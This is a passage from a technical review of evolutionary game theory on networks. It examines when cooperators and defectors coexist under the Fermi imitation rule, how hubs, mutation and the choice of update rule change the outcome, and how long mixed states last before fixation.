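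Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that the cooperative group around a hub loses stability if players can make mistakes, as the Fermi rule allows. In their simulations of 1,000 players with an average degree of 10, β = 1/2 and T = 1.5, cooperation still rose above its starting level of one half in the weak prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks. With S = −0.5, only a little cooperation survived, and only on networks with hubs.

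In Cimini and Sánchez's model, each player cooperates with some probability, and players copy one another's probabilities. By the end of a run, often only one probability remained. A cooperation level of 70 per cent can then mean that every player cooperates 70 per cent of the time, so the cooperation levels in this model are not evidence for coexistence.

### The same degrees with different links

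In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) tested whether the distribution of degrees decides the outcome by itself. They randomly rewired Barabási–Albert networks of 4,000 players while keeping every player's degree, which removes the tendency of hubs to link to other hubs. They used the same update rule as the earlier study by Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues.

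Cooperation was lower than on the original networks, but it still survived up to higher temptations than on random graphs without large hubs. Very few players cooperated permanently, and those who did sometimes formed several clusters. Most players kept switching strategies for b between 1.2 and 1.9. Hubs were still the most likely to cooperate. Two networks with identical degrees can have different mixtures, since one can have a solid core of cooperators while nearly everyone in the other keeps switching.

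Poncela and colleagues also made a calculation that is directly relevant to whether payoff differences by degree sustain coexistence. They grouped players by degree and tracked the share of cooperators in each group, ignoring which players were neighbours. A cooperator with k links earns k times the chance that a neighbour cooperates, and a defector with k links earns b times as much. The calculation therefore includes the full payoff advantage of hubs but leaves out clusters.

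If every degree class starts with the same share of cooperators, cooperators die out as soon as b exceeds 1, for a reason that also applies to the Fermi rule. A player with k links compares its payoff with that of a neighbour with k′ links. If the player defects and the neighbour cooperates, the neighbour's payoff lead is proportional to k′ − bk. If the player cooperates and the neighbour defects, the lead is proportional to bk′ − k, which is always larger when b is above 1. Both cases are equally likely, so defection gains on balance for every pair of degrees.

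Cooperators survived in the calculation only when they initially filled all the classes above a certain degree. Simulations with the same starting condition roughly agreed. From a random start, cooperators survived in simulations but not in the calculation. Payoff differences by degree therefore help whichever strategy occupies the hubs. Whether cooperators gain the hubs from a random start depends on who is next to whom.

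### Unequal degrees without unequal payoffs

Hubs lose their payoff advantage if players average their payoffs or count only one game. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* simulated several update rules on Barabási–Albert networks, including one that compares average payoffs. With noisy copying, cooperators and defectors coexisted at lower b, and one strategy took over at higher b. Regular graphs show a similar pattern, and the paper found no clear advantage of scale-free networks over random regular graphs.

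*Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) simulated 10,000 players using the Fermi rule at β = 1. Each player's payoff came from one game with a random neighbour, so a hub earned no more than anyone else. In the donation game, populations switched from nearly full cooperation to nearly full defection as the cost rose. The switch was sharpest on random regular graphs and more gradual on scale-free networks, which also had the least cooperation overall. Iyer and Killingback attribute the low cooperation to hubs having too many different neighbours to form a cooperative cluster.

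They report that, with an average degree of 4, cooperators won at costs up to about a third of the benefit. This threshold is puzzling because the pair approximation for the same rule predicts that cooperators survive only at costs of a few per cent. The ranking of the networks may hold, but the threshold needs an independent check.

Recent calculations for weak selection also show that inequality hurts cooperation when hubs earn no more than other players. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) analyses a donation game with averaged payoffs, in which each player consults some number of neighbours and gives its own strategy some weight. The Fermi rule is the case where a player consults one neighbour and weights both strategies equally. Under this rule, Wang's formula gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of −(N − 1) on regular networks. A negative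 ratio means that selection never favours paying to help others, only paying to harm them.

On scale-free networks, Wang finds that cooperation does better if hubs consult more neighbours and give more weight to their own strategy. Both changes depart from the Fermi rule. Wang compares the chances that a single cooperator or a single defector takes over the population, so the calculation cannot show whether the two strategies coexist. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) studies a family of local update rules that includes pairwise comparison. It finds that, at the same average degree, the threshold for cooperation is higher when degrees are unequal than when they are equal.

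### Recent simulations with accumulated payoffs

In *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, Pereda and Muller (2026) used the Fermi rule at K = 0.1 on Barabási–Albert networks and on random graphs of 1,000 players. Some cooperators in their model are vigilant, and a defector earns less from a cooperator who has vigilant players nearby. Populations typically ended close to full cooperation or full defection.

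This fits the threshold picture, but vigilance could produce the same split without hubs, because more cooperators mean more vigilance, which lowers the temptation to defect and brings in more cooperators. The result also appears on random graphs, which have no large hubs. Pereda and Muller also stopped a run once the average share of cooperators changed by less than 0.01 between successive periods of 100 rounds. This rule could end a run before the last defector hub switches, which took about 16,000 time units in one of Szolnoki and colleagues' runs.

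*Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph* reports that cooperation drops suddenly when the cost per link passes a critical value, but some cooperators persist alongside the defectors above it. The critical cost is 0.58 at T = 1.1. The simulations use 10,000 players and β = 100, with rare random switches that prevent either strategy from disappearing for good. The pair approximation puts the drop at nearly the same cost but predicts almost total defection above it.

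Close to the critical cost, the population alternates between nearly full cooperation and the mixture, and a random switch by a hub can tip it from one to the other. The long-run average share of cooperators is therefore a value the population rarely has. In the simulations, larger populations did not stay longer in each state, which the paper attributes to hubs. Random switching can also change the effect of degree in other ways. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) finds that unequal degrees make it easier for cooperation to become the more common strategy when outside influences often change players' strategies.

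### When degree differences support a mixture

Unequal degrees support a mixture when hubs keep cooperating while the players around them can still switch. An update rule without mistakes can maintain the mixture indefinitely, and the Fermi rule at low noise can do so for a long time. The hubs' large payoffs then determine who holds which strategy. Defectors survive among players with few links, where hubs influence them only through players who keep switching.

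Cooperators and defectors can also coexist when players average their payoffs or lose some payoff for each link, so that hubs earn little more than others. The network then behaves more like a regular graph, and any advantage for cooperators has to come mainly from clustering.

Unequal degrees lead one strategy to take over, instead of coexisting with the other, when hubs earn far more than their neighbours, influence one another and can still change strategy. When a hub switches, its neighbours tend to follow, so a strategy that takes over the hubs also takes over most of the population. Cooperators can then win at costs many times higher than those they survive on a regular graph, but they can also die out, and the starting strategies of a few players may decide which happens.

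## Does the mixed state last?

Under the Fermi rule, players can only copy strategies that somebody still holds. In a finite population without mutation, chance therefore eliminates either cooperation or defection for good eventually. This can take a few time units or far longer than any computer could simulate.

### Why every finite mixture ends

The players' next strategies depend only on their current strategies and on chance, so the population is a Markov chain. With N players it has 2^N possible states, and two of them, all-cooperation and all-defection, are absorbing, meaning that the population can never leave them.

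On a connected network of N players with K above zero, a mixture of cooperators and defectors eventually ends with probability 1. Any mixed arrangement can reach all-cooperation in at most N − 1 updates, because as long as defectors remain, at least one has a cooperating neighbour it can copy. Such a run of updates is usually very unlikely, but every step in it has a positive probability. Since there are finitely many arrangements, there is some p > 0 such that any mixture has at least probability p of ending within the next N − 1 updates. The probability that it survives n such periods is therefore at most (1 − p)^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) uses the same reasoning for networks whose links differ in strength.

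The argument fails if players never copy a poorer neighbour, because some of the necessary steps then have probability zero. That is why, in the earlier example without mistakes, two players could switch back and forth forever between a cooperating hub and a defector.

### What a population looks like before it fixates

de Oliveira and Dickman, in *How to simulate the quasi-stationary state*, describe such processes by considering only the runs that have not yet ended. They take the probability of each mixed state at time t and divide it by the probability that the process has survived until t. As t grows, these ratios settle at fixed values, which form the quasi-stationary distribution. From then on, a surviving run has the same chance of ending in every time unit, however old it is. The mean remaining lifetime is the inverse of that chance.

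A network of three players who are all neighbours is small enough to solve. The players play the snowdrift game with c = 0.5 and K = 0.4. With one cooperator, everyone earns 1. With two, the cooperators earn 1.25 each and the defector earns 2. The table gives the probabilities for a single update.

| Current state | No change | Change to the other mixture | Fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperator | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 (all-defection) |
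| Two cooperators | 0.667 | 0.289 | 0.044 (all-cooperation) |

Among the runs that are still mixed, the share with one cooperator soon settles at 57 per cent and the share with two at 43 per cent. Each further update then ends the mixed state in 11.4 per cent of these runs (0.57 × 0.167 + 0.43 × 0.044), so it lasts another 8.8 updates on average, or 2.9 time units.

Even this short-lived mixture has a quasi-stationary distribution, with an average of 48 per cent cooperators. The distribution describes a lasting mixture only if the mixture's lifetime is much longer than the time the population takes to settle into that distribution.

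### In what sense is the mixture an equilibrium?

The word "equilibrium" has several meanings in this subject, and the mixed state satisfies only some of them.

| Term | What it requires | Does the prisoner's dilemma mixture on a large grid qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No player would earn more by changing its own strategy alone | No |
| Evolutionarily stable strategy | A population that uses it resists a few players with any other strategy | No, because cooperators and defectors can each invade the other |
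| Rest point of an infinite population | The share of cooperators stays constant | Yes |
| Quasi-stationary state | The statistics stay constant until fixation | Yes, in a large finite population |

In a prisoner's dilemma with S below P, a player always earns more by defecting, so no cooperator in the mixture is playing a best reply, and all-defection is the only Nash equilibrium. All-cooperation is an absorbing state even though it is not a Nash equilibrium, because players change strategy only by copying a neighbor, and there are no defectors left to copy.

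In the weak prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator without cooperating neighbours earns nothing with either strategy, so cooperating is also a best reply. Any arrangement in which no two cooperators are neighbours is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But the cooperators that last under the Fermi rule sit in clusters. At b = 1.05, a cooperator inside a cluster would raise its payoff from 4 to 4.2 by defecting, but it doesn't switch because it has no defecting neighbour to copy.

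The snowdrift mixture comes closer to a Nash equilibrium. In a well-mixed population, cooperating with probability ρ* is evolutionarily stable, and both strategies earn the same payoff when a share ρ* of the population are pure cooperators. On the square grid at c = 0.5, a player does best to cooperate if it has at most two cooperating neighbours and to defect if it has three or four. Players who copy one another keep violating this condition, so the arrangement is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

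*On the Structure and Stability of Boundary Mixed Steady States* (Mocenni, Moraes and Santos, 2026) studies a model without chance, in which each node of a network holds a share of cooperators that rises if cooperating pays better there. A node with only one strategy can never regain the other, so every arrangement of all-cooperating and all-defecting nodes is a rest point, even if it is not a Nash equilibrium because some players could gain by switching. A rest point is generally unstable if some nodes are mixed and linked to each other while others are not mixed. This result does not rule out the Fermi mixture, in which no arrangement is at rest and only the statistics are steady.

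The rest point and the quasi-stationary state describe the same mixture in populations of different size. *Quasi-stationary states of game-driven systems* (2020) presents the quasi-stationary state as a way to reconcile the prediction of permanent coexistence in an infinite population with that of certain fixation in a finite one. Both predictions hold if the mixture's lifetime grows without limit as the population grows.

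### How the lifetime grows with the population

In the well-mixed snowdrift game, the probability that the next update adds a cooperator, divided by the probability that it removes one, is exactly exp[(U_C − U_D)/K] at any share of cooperators. If each player plays four games at c = 0.5 and earns the average payoff, then U_C − U_D = 2 − 3ρ, which is zero at ρ = 2/3.

To reach all-cooperation from there, the population has to gain N/3 cooperators against the odds. Over this range, defectors are ahead by 1/2 on average. Multiplying the ratios for all N/3 steps gives exp(−N/(6K)). To reach all-defection, it has to lose 2N/3 cooperators while they are ahead by 1 on average, which gives exp(−2N/(3K)). The first route is much more likely in a large population, so the mixture usually ends in all-cooperation, after a time that grows roughly as

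exp(N/(6K)).

At K = 0.4, the lifetime grows by a factor of about 64 for every ten additional players. The exponential factor in the lifetime is roughly 4,000 for 20 players, 10^9 for 50 and 10^18 for 100. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* finds the same exponential growth for the Moran process in games where the strategies coexist in an infinite population.

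More noise shortens the mixed state's lifetime. At K = 4, adding ten players multiplies the lifetime by only 1.5. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (2012) compares fixation times with mixing times, the time a population with mutation takes to approach its long-run distribution. In coexistence games, stronger selection lengthens the fixation time and shortens the mixing time, so mixtures form faster and last longer. In games where each strategy does best when common, stronger selection has the opposite effect on both times.

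### Long plateaus on grids and scale-free networks

Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, measured fixation times on square grids and scale-free networks, using the Fermi rule at K = 0.1. They simulated the snowdrift game, the weak prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game that players can decline to join. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating neighbour gives a cooperator a payoff of c and a defector a payoff of 1, so the temptation is b = 1/c. Every player revises its strategy in every round, whereas the standard rule updates one player at a time.

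Some populations fixated quickly, while in others cooperators and defectors coexisted for a very long time. The average fixation time over 100 runs rose sharply when c passed certain values. This happened in all three games on the square grid, and in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game on scale-free networks. In the snowdrift game on the grid, the rise was clear with only 25 players. In larger populations, fixation times became extremely long at some values of c.

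Individual runs fluctuated strongly, but the average share of cooperators over 1,000 runs reached a plateau and stayed there for a long time before drifting to its final value. Cheng and colleagues call the plateau a quasi-equilibrium. They point out that many earlier studies treated it as the permanent outcome. For example, some discarded the first 10,000 generations and averaged the next 1,000.

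They explain the long lifetimes with the matrix of transition probabilities between arrangements. Deleting the rows and columns for all-cooperation and all-defection leaves the probabilities of moving from one mixture to another. In the long run, each update multiplies the probability of still being mixed by λ, the spectral radius of the remaining matrix (the size of its largest eigenvalue). The mean time to fixation is of the order of 1/(1 − λ), so it is very long when λ is close to 1. In the example with three players, λ is 0.886, which gives the 8.8 updates calculated above.

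Cheng and colleagues computed λ for the snowdrift game on grids of 9 and 16 players. The values of 1/(1 − λ) were close to the simulated fixation times, and at low noise both rose sharply at the same c. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the change in λ causes the sharp rise in fixation time. But 1 − λ is the share of surviving runs that end in each step, so λ is more a restatement of the lifetime than a cause of it. It does not explain why a mixture lasts at one c and not at another. In the snowdrift game, that depends on whether each strategy earns more when it is rare.

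They also call the sharp rise a phase transition. Strictly, a phase transition requires an infinite population, and they acknowledge that they infer it from finite ones. The matrix is too large to use here, because even a 6 × 6 grid has about 69 billion arrangements.

For the 6 × 6 grid, they therefore simulated a modified game that returns to the previous arrangement whenever it reaches all-cooperation or all-defection. At c = 0.58, the modified game's average quickly settled at the plateau level of the original game. De Oliveira and Dickman warn that this kind of modification puts too much weight on states close to the absorbing one. The error is small when the mixture is long-lived. In the three-player example, the modified game gives 46 per cent cooperators, against 48 per cent in the quasi-stationary distribution.

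### Do hubs shorten the lifetime?

Assaf and Mobilia (2012), in *Metastability and anomalous fixation in evolutionary games on scale-free networks*, studied the snowdrift game under link dynamics, which picks a random link and, if it joins a cooperator and a defector, lets one impose its strategy on the other. When the share of cooperators in the network is ρ and the selection strength s is small, a cooperator succeeds at the rate 1 + s(S − P)(1 − ρ) and a defector at the rate 1 + s(T − R)ρ. These rates depend on the network-wide share ρ rather than on a player's neighbors, so clusters bring no advantage and hubs earn no more than other players.

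When everyone is linked to everyone, the mixture's lifetime grows exponentially with the population size N. Assaf and Mobilia reported much slower growth, a stretched exponential, on scale-free networks with degree exponents between 2 and 4. The degree exponent is the power in the degree distribution, and smaller values mean larger hubs. At exponent 3, the logarithm of the lifetime grew only as √N ln N, rather than in proportion to N.

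Sabsovich, Mobilia and Assaf (2017) corrected this result in *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs*. They simulated networks of up to about 200,000 players, compared with at most 4,000 in the earlier study. Under link dynamics, the lifetime grew as a pure exponential even on scale-free networks, so the stretched exponential had been an effect of small populations. The earlier theory had also used the wrong slow variable. It treated ω, the share of link ends that belong to cooperators, as preserved by blind copying, but link dynamics preserves ρ because the two players on a chosen link are equally likely to change.

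A stretched exponential does occur under the voter rule, which draws a random player and then one of its neighbours to copy, as the Fermi rule does. Blind copying in this order preserves ω, and hubs make ω fluctuate more. A player with k neighbours changes ω by k/(Nk̄) when it switches, so its contribution to the variance is proportional to k². Adding up these contributions shows that ω fluctuates as it would among

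N_eff = N × (average degree)² / (average squared degree)

players with equal degrees. This is the effective population size.

Suppose a network has 1,000 players, of whom 990 have four neighbours and ten are hubs with 100. The average degree is 4.96 and the average squared degree is 115.84, so the effective population N_eff is 212. If selection is so weak that the mixed state's lifetime grows as exp(0.02N) when all players have the same degree, this factor is about 5 × 10^8 for 1,000 players but only 70 for an effective population of 212.

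For degree exponents ν between 2 and 3, the largest hubs grow so fast with N that N_eff grows only as N to the power 2(ν − 2)/(ν − 1). The logarithm of the lifetime should grow in the same way, and Sabsovich and colleagues confirmed this in simulations.

| Degree exponent | Predicted power of N | Measured power of N |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.333 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |
| 2.5 | 0.667 | 0.68 ± 0.05 |
| 2.8 | 0.889 | 0.87 ± 0.19 |

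When ν = 2.5, making the population ten times as large multiplies the logarithm of its lifetime by only 4.6. On Barabási–Albert networks, where ν = 3, N_eff grows as N/ln N, which is only slightly slower than proportional to N. When ν is above 3, the logarithm of the lifetime is proportional to N.

Sabsovich and colleagues note that Fermi-like rules are nearly the same as their own rule under weak selection. Hubs should therefore shorten the lifetime of a snowdrift mixture under the Fermi rule too, if hubs earn no more than other players. Their calculation does not cover accumulated payoffs at moderate noise, where hubs also affect who copies whom.

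### What mutation changes

With mutation, a revising player sometimes changes strategy regardless of payoffs. Either strategy can then return after dying out, so the population has no absorbing states. Its long-run probabilities form a true stationary distribution, which does not depend on the starting arrangement.

If mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next occurs, the population is almost always uniform. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) analyses how rare they have to be. When the game itself produces a lasting mixture, mutations must be extremely rare, because one mutant can create a mixture with an exponentially long lifetime. If they are rare enough, the long-run average share of cooperators is the fraction of time the population spends in all-cooperation. For the three players above, this average is 13 per cent, while the quasi-stationary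 average, which covers only mixed states, is 48 per cent.

*How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (2017) reports that on scale-free networks under the Fermi rule, runs without mutation ended in all-cooperation or all-defection, but at a mutation rate of 0.01 both strategies coexisted in a single state. A likely reason is that each hub changes strategy by mutation about once every hundred time units, which can push the population across the threshold between the two outcomes.

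A mixture sustained by mutation is not evidence that the network protects cooperators. In a well-mixed donation game where defectors always earn 0.4 more than cooperators and K = 0.4, cooperators die out without mutation. If one revision in a hundred is a random switch of strategy, about 2 per cent of players cooperate in the long run. If one in ten is, 19 per cent do.

*Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* examines the case in which outside influences cause most changes of strategy. A revising player switches with probability μ whatever its neighbours do, and otherwise follows the Fermi rule. When μ is close to 1, players' strategies are nearly independent, and about half the population cooperates at any time. The small remaining effect of copying determines which strategy is more common.

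On a network where everyone has z neighbours, the condition follows from the payoffs on a single link. A cooperator facing a defector earns S on that link and (R + S)/2 on average in each of its other z − 1 games. The defector earns T and then (T + P)/2 on average in each of its others. Under weak selection, cooperators are in the majority if their payoff is higher, which means

(R − P)(z − 1)/(z + 1) > T − S.

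If players' degrees differ, z is replaced by κ, which is halfway between the average degree and the average degree of players' neighbours. Hubs raise κ, which makes the condition slightly easier to meet.

When players often switch strategy at random, cooperators are never the majority in a prisoner's dilemma, because T − S is always larger than R − P. In the snowdrift game with four neighbours, they are the majority only if c is below 0.46. The limit is 2/3 in a well-mixed population, and also on a regular network under weak selection without random switching. Frequent random switching lowers the limit on the network by breaking up clusters, so a cooperator on a C–D link no longer has the extra cooperating neighbour that copying would give it.

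The effect of degree also depends on the mutation rate, which is how often players switch strategy at random. Having more neighbours makes cooperation easier when mutation is frequent but generally makes it harder when mutation is rare. With rare mutation, cooperation can become the majority strategy in a prisoner's dilemma on networks with unequal degrees. Mutation favours neither strategy directly, but its rate can change which one is more common.

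### Telling a lasting mixture from a slow transient

A simulation that ends with both strategies present may be in a long-lived mixture, or it may be slowly approaching fixation. How the fixation time grows with population size distinguishes the two cases.

| Situation | Growth of the time to fixation |
|---|---|
| Defectors win in a well-mixed donation game | Doubling N adds a fixed amount |
| Players copy blindly in a well-mixed population | Proportional to N |
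| A strategy is exactly at its extinction threshold | As a power of N |
| Both strategies do better when rare | Exponential in N, or a stretched exponential with large hubs |

de Oliveira and Dickman measured the third case in the contact process, a simple model of an epidemic, on a ring. At the threshold, the lifetime grew as the length of the ring to the power 1.58, so doubling the ring tripled the lifetime. A mixture close to a threshold can therefore look stable for a long time in a large population without lasting as well as one further inside the coexistence range.

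Simulating a larger population for the same length of time does not help show whether the mixed state lasts. Takiguchi and Nemoto describe a case in their noise-free public goods game on a random regular graph with z neighbours, when the multiplication factor is above z + 1. Two neighbouring defectors earn less than the cooperators beside them, so only isolated defectors survive. These wander around the network and merge when they meet. Their share falls as 1/t and at any given time is the same in small and large populations. After 1,000 time units they look like a small stable minority, but by 10,000 their share is a tenth as large. Plotting the share against time on logarithmic axes shows a steady downward line instead of a plateau.

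Runs that start with few cooperators should also reach the same level of cooperation as runs that start with many. If they do not, the population may have two possible outcomes, or it may not have settled. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) warns that simulations with three or more strategies can give false results if the grid is too small or the run too short. A strategy can vanish by chance before it forms a group large enough to spread. The review recommends letting two candidate outcomes form in separate halves of a grid, then removing the border so that they compete directly.

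Averages over runs can hide a split between runs that end in all-cooperation and runs that end in all-defection, as in Pinheiro and Hartmann's results. In one case in the 2017 study of mutation, the average level of cooperation was 0.186, but 407 of the 500 runs had ended in all-defection and 93 in all-cooperation. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the distribution of final states and the number of runs that have fixated.

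Averaging only the surviving runs keeps fixated populations out of the average. But early averages still reflect the starting arrangement, and late ones are unreliable because few runs survive. De Oliveira and Dickman therefore simulate one long run and keep a list of states it has visited. Whenever the run is about to reach the absorbing state, they move it to a random state from the list. Close to a threshold, this takes about a tenth of the computing time of conventional simulations.

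*Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments* (Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of method with the Fermi rule in a model where players can copy both strategies and games. Because runs never end under this method, it gives an average share of cooperators even for populations that would fixate within a few time units. The average therefore needs to be reported with a lifetime, the mean time between replacements.

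Another option is to add a little mutation. *Mutation mitigates finite-size effects in spatial evolutionary games* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes this because chance can make a strategy dominate or disappear in a small network when it would not in a large one. Mutation can also shorten slow transients. In *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010), a mutation rate of one in a million greatly sped up the spread of cooperators who punish defectors on a 1,600 × 1,600 grid. Small mutation rates usually changed the final shares little. To check that a mixture does not depend on mutation, simulators can lower the rate step by step and see whether the shares approach a fixed level.

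A plateau can also last when the strategies occupy separate regions. *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes* (2026) varies the benefit of cooperation from place to place in populations that start with 10 per cent cooperators. When rich and poor sites alternated like a checkerboard, populations quickly approached full cooperation. When rich and poor sites lay in separate blocks, cooperation often stalled at an intermediate level for the rest of the simulation. The layout had only a modest effect on the probability of fixation, however.

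## Does coexistence depend on the Fermi rule, and do people follow it?

The Fermi rule is one of several ways players could learn from their neighbours. Some use more information, and some never let a player copy a neighbour who earns less. On the same network, changing the rule can turn coexistence into victory for one strategy, or the reverse.

### Four ways to copy

Earlier simulations have used both proportional imitation and copying the best, and neither rule lets a player copy a neighbour who earns less. Under proportional imitation, as under the Fermi rule, a player compares itself with one random neighbour, while a player who copies the best looks at all its neighbours. In death–birth updating, which comes from biology, a player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, with chances proportional to their payoffs. In one common version, the player also competes, so it may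 keep its strategy.

The last two columns give the probability that a defector on the square grid cooperates after revising its strategy, when b = 1.05 and two of its neighbours cooperate. The defector earns 2.1, and its two defecting neighbours earn 1.05 each. Its cooperating neighbours earn 3 and 1 in the first of these columns, and 1 each in the second.

| Rule | Payoffs compared | Can a player copy a poorer one? | Cooperators earn 3 and 1 | Both earn 1 |
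|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi, K = 0.4 | Own and one neighbour's | Yes | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Proportional imitation | Own and one neighbour's | No | 0.05 | 0 |
| Copy the best | Own and all neighbours' | No | 1 | 0 |
| Death–birth | Own and all neighbours' | Yes | 0.49 | 0.32 |

In the last column, switching is a mistake because the defector already earns the most. These mistakes are far more common under death–birth updating than under the Fermi rule at this noise level.

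### One block of cooperators, four outcomes

In the earlier example, a long block of cooperators on a ring slowly disappears under the Fermi rule at b = 1.05 and K = 0.4. The cooperator at each end of the block earns 1, the defector beside it earns 1.05, and the cooperator on its other side earns 2. The same block evolves differently under the other rules.

| Rule | Average change in the block per unit of time |
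|---|---|
| Fermi, K = 0.4 | Loses 0.06 members |
| Proportional imitation | Loses 0.02 members |
| Copy the best | No change, ever |
| Death–birth | Gains 0.46 members |

Under proportional imitation, the end cooperator sometimes copies the richer defector, but the defector never copies the cooperator. If each player copies the highest earner among itself and its neighbours, the end cooperator copies its inner neighbour, who earns 2, and so keeps cooperating. The defector also keeps its strategy because it earns more than the cooperator beside it, so the block doesn't change for any b between 1 and 2. Under death–birth updating, the end cooperator switches with probability 0.26 and the defector with probability 0.49, because the defector's other neighbour earns nothing and so hardly competes. The block grows on average if b is below about 1.73.

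A frozen block, like the permanent cooperators around hubs under proportional imitation, lasts only as long as nobody makes a mistake. Mixtures in which players keep switching depend less on this. For example, cooperators and defectors coexisted over a range of parameter values on Santos and Pacheco's rings under proportional imitation.

### What changes when selection is weak

At very high noise, the Fermi rule rules out coexistence in the weak prisoner's dilemma, because the network lowers S and raises T. Under death–birth updating it can do the opposite. Roca and colleagues quote Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas for both rules. With four neighbours, R = 1 and S = P = 0, the amount that the network adds to S and takes from T is

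−(b − 1)/2 under the Fermi rule, and [4 − 3(b − 1)]/14 under death–birth updating.

At b = 1.5, the death–birth formula gives 0.18. The population then behaves like a well-mixed one playing a snowdrift game with S = 0.18 and T = 1.32, where the stable share of cooperators is 36 per cent. The formula predicts coexistence for b between about 1.24 and 2.33, and below that range it predicts that everyone cooperates.

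### Simulations on the same networks

Copying the best gives cooperators their largest advantage. In the survey by Roca and colleagues, a straight front of cooperators on the eight-neighbour grid advances under this rule as long as T − S is below 5/3. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, this means a temptation b below about 1.67, because a cooperator on the front earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 3b.

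The first defector to switch to cooperation is also less likely to switch back than under the Fermi rule. At b = 1.2, it earns only 3, while the defectors beside it now earn 4.8. But the cooperator directly behind it earns 6, and a player who looks at all its neighbours copies that cooperator. Under the Fermi rule, it might look at a defector instead.

Other changes to the rule mattered less. Letting players check all their neighbours under proportional imitation caused only small changes, and death–birth updating weakened the influence of the network. Updating players one at a time instead of all at once rarely mattered, except in some snowdrift games where players copied their best-scoring neighbour.

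Cimini and Sánchez found that death–birth updating had a larger effect. In their simulations at T = 1.5, proportional imitation gave almost the same results as the Fermi rule, with little cooperation at S = −0.5. Under both death–birth updating and copying the best, cooperation survived on every fixed network they tried, but not when they rewired the network after each round.

The weak-selection formula predicts that everyone defects under death–birth updating at T = 1.5 and S = −0.5 with ten neighbours, and Roca and colleagues saw little cooperation under this rule. Cimini and Sánchez's results may differ because their players have probabilities of cooperating instead of fixed strategies.

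In *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2010), players who copied a neighbour's strategy also copied its update rule. The networks had 5,000 players with six neighbours on average, and ranged from random graphs to scale-free networks. Proportional imitation displaced a death–birth rule on all of them. It supported cooperators up to a temptation of about b = 1.2 on random graphs, and up to much higher temptations on scale-free networks.

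When copying the best competed with the death–birth rule on random graphs, cooperators ended up copying the best and defectors ended up using the death–birth rule. On scale-free networks, adding a few players who copied the best to a majority using proportional imitation raised cooperation, even though there was less cooperation when everyone copied the best than when everyone used proportional imitation. Cardillo and colleagues suggest that rules that cause frequent changes tend to die out, because each change can replace a player's rule as well as their strategy. A rule can therefore outcompete others without describing learning better. They did not include the Fermi rule in the competition.

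Under all these rules, a network can protect cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma, and hubs usually extend that protection when payoffs are accumulated. The rule affects the temptation at which cooperators die out and whether, below that temptation, both strategies coexist or only one survives.

### Do people copy their neighbours?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured the rule in an experiment. They divided 400 biology students into 25 groups of 16, and each group played 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid with opposite edges joined. In each round, a player made one choice, to cooperate or defect, which applied to all four neighbours. The payoffs per game were T = 0.40, R = 0.30, P = 0.10 and S = 0 euros. Players then saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 the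 players moved to new random positions after every round.

About 70 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round, both with fixed neighbours and with changing ones. Cooperation then declined, with no significant difference between the two settings, and no stable clusters of cooperators formed.

The researchers fitted the Fermi function to every decision in which a player had a neighbour with the other strategy. They compared the player's payoff with that of the highest-earning such neighbour, whereas the standard rule picks a neighbour at random. The best fit was β = 1.20 ± 0.25, or K of about 0.83 euros. At this value, a player would switch strategy 77 per cent of the time if that neighbour earned one euro more.

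The value of K depends on the units used for payoffs. Mutual cooperation earned 0.20 euros more per game than mutual defection. If that difference is rescaled to 1, as in the simulations, the fitted K is about 4.2, which is a lot of noise. Cooperators and defectors also behaved differently, which the fitted curve doesn't show. In separate fits, a cooperator whose payoff equalled the neighbour's switched with probability 0.53 and a defector with probability 0.31, whereas the Fermi rule gives 0.5 for both.

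### Switching without a model

Imitation cannot explain why a player abandons a strategy that all their neighbours share. Traulsen and colleagues found that cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection with probability 0.28 ± 0.07, and defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation with probability 0.25 ± 0.01. The first estimate comes from only 45 decisions, the second from 1,400. Some of these players may have had reasons to switch, such as expecting a neighbour to defect soon, so "spontaneous" here means any switch that copying does not explain.

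Switching at these rates would produce a mixture by itself. If players did nothing else, the share of cooperators would settle at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.28), or 47 per cent, on any network and with any payoffs. The switching would also break up clusters of cooperators. If each member of a block of four cooperators defected with probability 0.28 per round, the block would stay intact for one round 27 per cent of the time and for five rounds about one time in 700.

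Without spontaneous switching, the Fermi rule would not predict a mixture of cooperators and defectors in this game. The payoffs equal those of a donation game plus a constant, and the cost of cooperating is half the net benefit. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations, cooperators could survive only when the cost was at most about 2 per cent of the net benefit. The cooperation in the experiment is therefore poor evidence that a grid protects cooperators.

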